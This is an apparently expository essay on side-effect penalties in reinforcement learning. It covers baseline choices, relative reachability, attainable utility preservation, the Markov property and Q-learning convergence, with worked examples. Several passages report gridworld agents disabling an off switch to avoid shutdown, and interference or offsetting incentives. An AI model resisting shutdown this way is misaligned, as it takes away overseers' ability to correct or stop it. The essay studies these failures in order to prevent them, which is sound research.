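# Optimizing side-effect penalties defined by what a baseline policy would have done

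## Side-effect penalties, baseline policies and the Markov property

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A human designer writes the reward function. The side-effects problem is that a reward for finishing a task leaves out nearly everything else the designer cares about. For example, a household robot might be rewarded for carrying a box across a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. Unless the reward function includes a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot loses no reward by breaking it and saves a few steps. The designer can add a penalty for each kind of accident, but only for those that someone has foreseen or witnessed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a DeepMind paper (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), relates this difficulty to the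 frame problem of classical AI, which is how to specify all the things that an action does not change.

A side-effect penalty lowers the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than the task requires, whatever the change is, so designers don't have to list every change to avoid. To tell what the agent changed, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Many proposals use a baseline policy, a default course of action that is usually to do nothing, and compare the actual world with the one this policy would have produced. This can conflict with standard learning algorithms, which assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. One cannot always tell from a room's current state how it would look if a robot had done nothing all morning.

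### Why the reward has to come from the present

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. They also assume that neither $P$ nor $r$ changes over time. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, given the state. The agent's aim is to maximize the expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

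$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t)$$

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the largest expected return available to an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The Bellman optimality equation ties these numbers to one another:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation reduces a problem about the entire future to a problem about one step, which is possible because each next state has a single value regardless of how or when the agent reached it. Chen and colleagues also prove that applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at $Q^*$ shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size. The equation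 therefore has exactly one solution, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to it.

Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this family, does the same from experience, without knowing $P$. It stores one number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. After every step, on which the agent has received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, the algorithm moves that number a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate:

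$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

This is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only under certain conditions. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, state two of the conditions. The agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and both transitions and rewards must be Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Otherwise, they write, the expectations have no stable solution. A process with Markov transitions but a reward that depends on the history of states and actions is called a non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP).

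Non-Markovian rewards are fairly common. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that should earn reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it, while the state records only current requests and deliveries. In the data, this problem appears as what Hyde and Santos call a reward conflict, where two transitions have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. A side-effect penalty is Markovian if the current transition is enough to compute it, without the time step or earlier history.

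### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split side-effect penalties into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is the baseline state, here $b_t$, with which the penalty compares the agent's state at time $t$. The other is the deviation measure $d$, a function that gives the distance of the current state from the baseline state. At each step the agent receives

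$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against it.

The penalty has a weight, $\beta$, because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would stop it from making one, however much the designer wanted it. With a weighted penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This depends on setting $\beta$ well. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. Designers rarely have such a measure outside a test environment.

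*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form. It subtracts $\beta$ times a rate of harm from an outcome, and measures harm relative to a reference action that the designer either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy.

### Three baselines and what each one needs

All three standard baselines are easy to state once the agent has a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing for one step.

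The starting state baseline is the state in which the agent began, $b_t = s_0$. Computing it requires only a record of that state, with no need to track time or make predictions. If every episode begins in the same state, the baseline is a constant.

The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now had the baseline policy run since the start of the episode. If the baseline policy is to take no-ops, $b_t$ is the state reached from $s_0$ after $t$ no-ops. Computing $b_t$ requires the starting state, the number of steps since then, and a way of knowing what the no-ops would have done, such as a simulator. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that in a stochastic environment $b_t$ is generally a random variable, so there may be no single state to compare with.

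*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. Computing it requires the state the agent has just left, $s_{t-1}$, and a prediction of what a single no-op would have done there, but not the time step.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function $b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)$ of the starting state, the previous state and the time. The difficulty comes from the time argument, which only the initial inaction baseline uses.

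Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should be a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe. For example, a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is neither penalized for events it did not cause nor rewarded for preventing them. This seems more consistent with what a side effect is, but it doesn't resolve the car example. The 2018 paper had already acknowledged that if a no-op on a winding road always ends in a crash, the agent will receive no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

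### Measuring the deviation

A raw count of differences between two worlds would be useless because, as Naiff and Goel point out, every action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the atomic level, most of them insignificant. The two main deviation measures instead compare what the agent could still do from each state.

Both build on reachability. For states $x$ and $y$, let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1. Then

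$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

which is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest measure would be $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It has an obvious defect. Once the agent has broken one vase the baseline state is out of reach, the penalty stands at its maximum, and ninety-nine more vases are free.

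Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a world consists of three vases, each whole or broken, so it has eight possible states. Set $\gamma_r = 1$. With all three vases whole, the agent can reach all eight states. It can reach four after breaking one vase, two after breaking two, and one after breaking all three. Against a baseline with every vase whole, the penalties for breaking one, two and three vases are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The penalty increases with the damage, but breaking the second vase adds only half as much to it as breaking the first.

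Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the reaching of states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which can be arbitrary. Let $V_i(s)$ be the best discounted total of the $i$-th auxiliary reward that the agent could collect starting from $s$. In the notation above,

$$d_{AU}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|V_i(b_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

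Turner and colleagues themselves wrote the penalty using action values, as the sum of $|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$ over the auxiliary functions, where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. This version has the stepwise baseline built in.

Because attainable utility takes absolute values, it penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only lost options. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that stops people from switching it off can do more than it could have done in the baseline world, where it is off, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this. The 2018 experiments support their argument. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents with loss-only variants of either measure disabled an off switch, while agents with variants that counted both gains and losses did not. However, as Krakovna and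 colleagues note, penalizing gains also discourages changes people would welcome.

### Interference and offsetting

An agent interferes when it prevents changes that would have happened without it, only to lower its penalty. Suppose a customer in a conveyor-belt restaurant is about to eat a dish of sushi. An agent with the starting state baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would make many earlier states unreachable.

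Offsetting means undoing one's own earlier effect to return to the baseline, which can be good or bad. For example, an agent may earn a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and smashes. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can collect the reward and then return to the baseline by putting the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues built both scenes as gridworlds, small simulated worlds of squares, and trained tabular Q-learning agents in them for 10,000 episodes, averaging over 20 random seeds. Scores ran from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state baseline and near 1 with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the initial inaction baseline, while every penalty did well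 with the stepwise inaction baseline. The team designed these worlds to bring out the incentives, so the scores are evidence that the incentives exist, but only weak evidence of how often they would matter elsewhere.

The 2020 paper defined interference precisely. An interference incentive exists if, when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains, some policy does better from the initial state than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their auxiliary reward, which runs the baseline policy from the start of the episode, creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment. This is a good reason to want the initial inaction baseline, but it is also the baseline that depends on the time step.

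### One state, two penalties

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent can receive different penalties for visiting the same state at different times, because the baseline state may have changed between visits. A simplified version of the vase on the belt shows this.

Suppose that without the agent the vase is whole at times 0, 1 and 2 and broken from time 3 on. The agent lifts it off at once and collects its reward, so that from time 1 the state is just "vase safe", where the agent can wait or smash the vase. Let the deviation be 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta = 1$. Waiting at time 1 incurs a penalty of 0, since the vase is whole in both worlds at time 2. Waiting at time 2 incurs a penalty of 1, since at time 3 the vase is broken in the baseline world. The state, action and next state are the same both times but the penalties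 differ, which is a reward conflict in exactly the sense of Hyde and Santos.

One might hope that the algorithm would average the two penalties and muddle through. Q-learning does sometimes work on processes that are not Markov: *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an example in which it converges to the optimal action values of a non-Markovian reward process. The Markov property is thus sufficient for convergence and not always necessary. In the vase example, however, convergence would not help, because the best action itself depends on the time. The cheapest plan is to wait at time 1 and smash at time 2, for a total penalty of 0. An agent that sees only the state has to treat the two moments alike. If it always waits, it pays 1 on every step from time 2 onwards; if it always smashes, it pays 1 straight away. Choosing at random does not get it to 0 either. (That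 the cheapest plan is to smash a vase one has just rescued is the offsetting problem again, and a fault of the penalty. Whether a learning algorithm can find the cheapest plan is a separate matter.)

The conflict arises only in a world that changes by itself. If nothing moves unless the agent moves it, $t$ no-ops lead from $s_0$ back to $s_0$, so the initial inaction baseline coincides with the starting state baseline and the penalty is Markovian. But such a world also gives little reason to prefer the inaction baseline, because there is nothing for the agent to interfere with. Losing a guarantee does not always mean failure in practice, either. Most of the 2018 agents with this baseline learned to offset in the vase world whenever their penalty favoured it. One variant did so only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to probable convergence issues.

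### What the Markov property is for

In July 2020, Victoria Krakovna, first author of both DeepMind papers, posted *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020). She wrote that a baseline should penalize delayed effects, avoid interference incentives, and have the Markov property. She left a fourth requirement, avoiding the bad kind of offsetting, to the task reward. Each of the three baselines fails one of the first three requirements: the starting state baseline creates interference, the stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects, and the initial inaction baseline is not Markovian. She suggested fixing the initial inaction baseline, for instance by sampling the comparison.

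Flo, a commenter who had summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, asked why the Markov property was desirable. Flo assumed it was meant to make standard reinforcement learning techniques easier to apply, and did not see how one of the proposed repairs, which made the penalty depend on the agent's whole policy, would help with that. Krakovna agreed about the purpose and defended the repair. This agreement matters because, if the Markov property is only a means of making standard methods work, a penalty that lacks it is no worse as long as those methods can be made to work some other way. The remaining question is what drawbacks that other way has.

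Researchers have proposed four main solutions. The first compares a single step at a time, so the penalty is Markovian from the outset. The second keeps the start-of-episode comparison and enlarges the state to include a clock or the baseline state. The third attaches a finite memory to the reward, as reward machines do, which may achieve the same result with less added information. The fourth samples the comparison. These solutions differ in how they handle delayed effects and in how they handle chance events, which make it unclear which counterfactual world should count. They also differ in whether the agent can lower its penalty by manipulating the comparison, and in how practical they are when the baseline can't be run in a small simulated world.

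## The first view: compare each action with doing nothing, so that the penalty is an ordinary reward

The easiest way to keep a side-effect penalty Markovian is to look back only one step. The stepwise inaction baseline does this by replacing only the agent's last action with a no-op. Turner and colleagues built a complete method on this baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their 2018 paper. Both teams argued for it mainly because of the incentives it gives the agent, but it also turns the penalty into an ordinary reward, which standard algorithms can optimize without modification.

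### The case for comparing one step at a time

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will often get the reward function wrong. They treat design as a game played in rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct their mistakes. A correction is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but if the robot wrecks an expensive machine on the way, the designers are worse off in every later round, however good their correction is. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, which nobody has written down yet. Turner and colleagues propose that it instead preserve its ability to pursue a range of other objectives, because they expect these abilities to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of nearly every purpose that needs a clean floor.

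Judging whether an action preserved an ability requires a baseline for comparison. Turner and colleagues reject the starting state because it penalizes the agent for natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. They reject the initial inaction baseline because of offsetting, since a robot that rescues a vase keeps being penalized for that one rescue until the vase breaks. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot only once. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty falls on the same step as the reward for the rescue, so the robot has nothing to gain from undoing the rescue later. Doing nothing is never penalized, at least in a deterministic world, because the comparison is then between a state and itself.

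Turner and colleagues also argue from the role of other people, reading each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designers' purposes. The starting state baseline fits a world that someone arranged before the agent began, and the initial inaction baseline fits one in which someone started useful processes that continue on their own. The stepwise baseline fits a world that people keep rearranging in response to the agent. Suppose a robot moves a table and the owner then moves the chairs to match. A comparison with the room as it would have been without the robot penalizes the robot for the moved chairs, whereas the stepwise comparison starts from the new arrangement. This seems right if the owner had a chance to respond and was content, but less clearly right if the owner was out of the house.

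### Why the penalty is Markovian

Suppose first that the world is deterministic, and let $I(s)$ be the state to which one no-op leads from $s$. For a move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the stepwise penalty is

$$d(s_{t+1};\, I(s_t))$$

If two histories end in the same state $s$ and the agent takes the same action $a$ after each, the next state and $I(s)$ are the same in both cases, so the penalty is too. Nothing else about the histories matters, including their length. Under the initial inaction baseline, the second argument would be $I^{t+1}(s_0)$ instead of $I(s)$, so the penalty would also depend on the time step.

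Chance events do not spoil the proof. If the next state and the baseline state are separate random draws, the expected penalty for taking $a$ in $s$ is

$$\sum_{s'} \sum_{b} P(s' \mid s,a)\, P(b \mid s,\varnothing)\, d(s';b)$$

which depends only on $s$ and $a$. It may not be the penalty one wants, since even an agent that does nothing now pays whenever the two draws differ. A footnote to the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the result as a mix of an impact penalty and a measure of the environment's randomness. It is still Markovian, however. Subtracting it from the task reward leaves a function of state and action, so the Bellman optimality equation holds and has exactly one solution.

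### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies the task reward $R$ and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The set need not contain the correct objective, and in the experiments the functions are random. Each $R_i$ has its own optimal action values $Q_i$, the values for an agent that cares about $R_i$ and nothing else. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which it changes these values compared with the no-op:

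$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

Writing the penalty with action values has two advantages over comparing states directly. First, an action value averages over everything that might happen next, so the no-op has a penalty of exactly 0 even when events are partly random. Second, the agent doesn't have to predict what a no-op would have done. It only needs $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which it can learn by sometimes doing nothing in $s$ and observing what follows. The one-step form of AUP therefore needs no model of the environment.

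The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, this can be the agent's total ability to collect them after a no-op:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then optimizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty} / \text{Scale}$$

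where all the terms refer to the current state and action, and $\lambda$, at least 0, does the work of $\beta$ in the general form. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong $R$ might be.

Scaling makes $\lambda$ easier to choose. In most of their test worlds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so every $Q_i$ for this last move is 0. The penalty before scaling then equals the scaling term, and the move is worth $1 - \lambda$. So an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes, whichever random functions it has drawn. A designer can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low and waiting for damage.

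Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a constant does not change the scaled penalty, because the constant cancels. Adding a constant $b$ to them should have no effect either, since the best policy for each reward stays the same. But it raises every action value by $b/(1-\gamma)$, which increases the scaling term and does not change the unscaled penalty. At the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.996, adding 1 to an auxiliary reward adds 250 to the scaling term. Turner and colleagues prove that AUP is unaffected by both kinds of change if the designer scales by the penalty of some mild action instead.

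After each move, the agent applies the Q-learning update to every auxiliary table, using that table's own reward $R_i$, and to one more table that uses $R_{\text{AUP}}$, all with the same learning rate $\alpha$. The same experience can train all the tables because Q-learning can learn the best way to pursue one goal from actions chosen to pursue another. The auxiliary tables add $n$ updates per step.

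### One update in numbers

Suppose a robot stands in front of a vase that blocks the short way across a room. The first auxiliary reward depends mostly on whole vases, and the second on being at the far side of the room. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The robot pushes through the vase and receives a task reward of 1 and auxiliary rewards of 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. In the state it reaches, the highest action value is 1 in the first table and 5 in the second.

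| Auxiliary table | Value of the no-op | Old value of pushing | New estimate | Updated value of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 | 2.0 |
| $Q_2$ | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.0 | 5.0 |

The penalty is $|2.0 - 5.5| + |5.0 - 4.5| = 4.0$. The robot has lost most of its ability to do anything with a whole vase, and it has also gained a little by getting across the room a step earlier, which AUP counts as a change too. The scaling term is $5.5 + 4.5 = 10$, so

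$$R_{\text{AUP}} = 1 - 0.5 \times \frac{4.0}{10} = 0.8$$

If the best action in the new state has a value of 3 in the AUP table, the new estimate is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.5$. An old value of 3.1 therefore moves to 3.3.

The robot is still learning how much it loses by pushing. If nothing else changes, further visits will lower $Q_1$ for pushing to 1.1. For the same action in the same state, the penalty will then be 4.9 and $R_{\text{AUP}}$ will be 0.755.

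### Learning from a reward that is still moving

The proof that the penalty is Markovian applies only to the true action values. While the agent is still learning them, its data contain reward conflicts similar to those that Hyde and Santos describe, and the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning doesn't apply directly. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates still converge. They first show that the auxiliary tables converge, then use this to show that the main estimates do too.

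Each auxiliary table is learned by ordinary Q-learning with a fixed reward, so it converges by the standard theorem as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, even if it is acting to maximize $R_{\text{AUP}}$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, every auxiliary value is therefore eventually within $\varepsilon/2n$ of its limit. The penalty contains two such values for each of the $n$ functions, so its total error is then below $\varepsilon$, which means the penalty converges. The scaling term also converges and stays above some positive number, so the penalty divided by the scaling term converges, and so does $R_{\text{AUP}}$.

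It remains to show that the table for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ converges. If a reward function is off by at most $\delta$ on every step, the discounted sum of rewards is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Once $R_{\text{AUP}}$ is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of its limit, the optimal action values for the current reward are therefore within $\varepsilon/2$ of those for the final reward. Q-learning eventually brings the agent's estimates within another $\varepsilon/2$, so the total error is below $\varepsilon$. Turner and colleagues present this as a proof outline, and its last step is somewhat loose because it treats Q-learning as having a limit while the reward is still changing. This gap looks easy to close, since standard convergence results for Q-learning allow an error in the updates if it vanishes over time.

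The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and auxiliary functions, and a discount factor below 1. The agent must keep exploring forever while becoming greedy in the limit. Its learning rates must sum to infinity so that it can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum so that noise averages out. These assumptions are standard for Q-learning. The only extra assumption is that the scaling term is positive and converges. This fails if the agent can reach a state where it must still act but from which it can collect no auxiliary reward.

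Turner and colleagues' experiments do not meet these conditions exactly. Their learner used a constant learning rate of 1, which is harmless when taking the same action in the same state always has the same result. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then took a random action a fifth of the time for 2,000 more. Each episode ended after at most 20 steps, but the agent could not observe the time step, so the ending was not quite Markovian given what it could observe. The method still worked in most of these worlds, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

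### What the theorem leaves open

The agent converges to the optimal policy for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, but convergence doesn't show that anyone would want that policy. Turner, who invented AUP, writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the most obvious question he left unanswered is why AUP works at all.

Turner has parts of an answer. AUP barely penalizes movements that the agent can reverse, and the penalty can be large only if the action changes which states the agent can reach. The penalty is also, roughly, at least as large as the difference between the agent's power after the action and its power after the no-op, where power means its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This helps explain why AUP discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. The sources differ on how many auxiliary functions are needed. The 2019 paper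 reports that five random functions were enough, while the conclusion of the thesis gives over a dozen for the same small worlds and adds that a single function did best in a larger game. Turner has a bound on how many random functions it takes to approximate the penalty, but not on how many it takes to prevent side effects. He also has no guarantee that an AUP agent does well once the designers correct its objective, which was the original reason for the method.

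The thesis does derive a related reward from such a game. An agent acts without knowing its objective, and a human reveals it after a random delay, with probability $p$ at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing, with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$,

$$\bar{R}(s_t) - \frac{p}{1-p}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_R(b_t)\big] - V_R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the plausible objectives, $V_R$ is the best return available under objective $R$, and $b_t$ is the initial inaction baseline. The penalty depends on time only through $V_R(b_t)$. The agent cannot change this term, so it adds the same constant to the return of every policy and can be deleted. What is left depends only on the current state. A penalty with a start-of-episode baseline is therefore easy to optimize if it is a plain difference between two values. It is harder to optimize if it takes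 the absolute value or counts only losses, because the baseline then no longer separates out as a constant. AUP takes absolute values, so this derivation does not justify it directly. AUP gets its Markov property from the stepwise baseline instead.

In a more recent experiment, an agent optimizes such a penalty successfully and still behaves badly. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their scene on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and can smash vats in its way. They used the stepwise penalty with random auxiliary rewards, counted only losses, and trained the policy with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table of action values.

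With nobody in the vat, the penalty worked as Tong and colleagues intended, raising the share of vats left whole from about 4% to over 99%. When they put a person in the vat, an agent without the penalty rescued that person 99% of the time, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. The agent with the penalty almost always left the vat whole, rescuing the person in only 0.3% of cases. To get it to smash the vat, Tong and colleagues had to add a reward for improving the other person's prospects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that in work on side effects, the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. A penalty of 0 means that the agent changed nothing, even if that left a person in the vat.

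The same experiment shows that the penalty fits easily into other learning methods. Tong and colleagues kept the highest estimate so far of each auxiliary value. This can work in a deterministic world, but in a world with chance events the estimate would reflect the luckiest outcome the agent had seen. Tong and colleagues also stored each transition with the penalty as computed at the time, so the network went on learning from early, inaccurate penalties. Their agents still learned the intended behaviour, but Turner and colleagues' proof does not cover either change or the use of a neural network.

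### Inaction rollouts

Comparing one action with one no-op can miss delayed effects. Auxiliary values include future rewards, but they are calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which may include repairing the damage. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it remains on. Disabling the switch at once has an auxiliary value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting one step has nearly the same value, because the best auxiliary policy then disables the switch on the next step. They put the resulting penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor. (By their definitions the one-step penalty seems to be 0, since the agent stays on throughout in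 both cases, which makes the problem slightly worse.) This is why model-free AUP failed their off-switch test.

The remedy is to compare two inaction rollouts. An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows if the agent does nothing from some point on. One starts from the state the agent has reached and the other from the stepwise baseline state. A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes this as comparing the agent's action followed by $k$ no-ops with $k+1$ no-ops. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on at the end of one rollout and off at the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

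Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time. Their planning agents, which had perfect models, looked nine steps ahead, and the results did not depend on the exact number as long as it left time for the relevant events. This is simple to compute, but, as Krakovna and colleagues object, it misses anything that happens after the chosen time. They use the whole rollout instead. Let $V_x(s)$ be any of the values that a deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of a state $x$ or the attainable return of an auxiliary reward $x$. The rollout value is its discounted average over a future of no-ops:

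$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

The penalty then compares $RV_x(s_{t+1})$ with $RV_x(I(s_t))$, and the rest of the deviation measure is unchanged. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so in a world where nothing moves by itself the rollout value equals $V_x(s)$.

In a deterministic world there is no need to add up an infinite series for every state. Splitting off the first term gives

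$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\, V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

(Krakovna and colleagues print this with the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which does not follow from their definition.)

For example, suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, from which it will fall and break two steps later. Let $V_x$ be 1 while it is still possible to have a whole vase and 0 afterwards, and set $\gamma = 0.9$. Straight after the action, the vase is whole and the agent could still take it off the belt, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 0. We can work backwards to find the rollout value, starting from the broken vase, where it is 0. One step before the vase breaks, the value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$, and two steps before, it is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have stayed safe and the rollout value would be 1. The loss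 is therefore 0.81, and the agent is penalized for it on the step when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues' comparison at a single time would give 1 if the rollouts ran for two steps or more, and 0 if they ran for only one.

Rollouts preserve the Markov property. They run forward from the present, and $RV_x$ is a fixed function of the state, so the penalty still depends only on $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$. But the agent now has to know where a no-op leads from every state in the rollout, including states it may seldom have visited. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict these outcomes and left computing the baseline without such a model to future work. The model only has to cover the no-op. The agent may not even need an explicit model, because the recursion has the form of a Bellman equation for a policy of always doing nothing, and an agent that took enough no-ops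 could in principle learn rollout values from experience. Chance events are another obstacle. Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for their off-switch world, because their implementation assumes a deterministic environment and that world isn't one.

Because the penalty compares two totals, a loss at one time can cancel a gain at another. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single value $V_x$, a loss of 0.9 now and a gain of 1 on the next step cancel exactly. The forum post *(In)action rollouts* considers a stricter measure that takes the difference at each step and then adds up the differences. This measure is Markovian for the same reason, but its recursion runs over pairs of states rather than single states, so a table of its values would be much larger.

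Rollouts can also penalize the agent too much. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing soon crashes. If the agent turns the wheel to stay on the road, the penalty compares a future in which it turns and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. Both futures end in a crash, but at different times and places, so the agent is penalized for steering at every bend. In a later reply under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a commenter acknowledges that this is a general problem with rollouts and still needs fixing. One possible fix is a better default policy. *(In)action rollouts* points out that any fixed policy can replace the no-op policy in generating the rollout, and that the penalty remains Markovian if this policy chooses its actions from the current state alone. For a car, the default policy might be to follow the road. Krakovna and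 colleagues had suggested the same default, but warned that such a policy is hard to define independently of the task.

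## The second view: keep the start-of-episode baseline and enlarge the state

Switching to the stepwise baseline makes the penalty Markovian, but it also changes the penalty. A designer who wants the original comparison, with a world in which the agent never acted, can instead keep the penalty and enlarge the state the learner sees. Krakovna and colleagues returned to the original comparison in their 2020 paper because the stepwise one can miss delayed effects. The initial inaction baseline makes the penalty non-Markovian only because it depends on something the state leaves out. State augmentation adds the missing information, either as a clock or as the baseline state itself.

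### Ten steps on a belt

Suppose a vase starts a ten-step episode on a conveyor belt. If nobody touches it, it is intact at steps 1 to 3, then falls off the end and stays broken at steps 4 to 10. On each step the agent can do nothing, lift the vase off the belt to a safe place, or smash it. The agent cannot put the vase back. After each step the agent receives a penalty of 1 if the vase's condition differs from its condition in the baseline world, and 0 otherwise.

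| Course of action | Penalty at steps 1–3 | Penalty at steps 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the vase off at once and keep it safe | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Smash the vase with the first action | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Saving the vase incurs a larger penalty than smashing it, which may seem perverse. This is partly because the deviation measure is crude, and we will see that a better one reverses the order. For now, the totals matter only as a target. A learning algorithm that optimizes this penalty should be able to learn that these three plans have total penalties of 0, 7 and 3.

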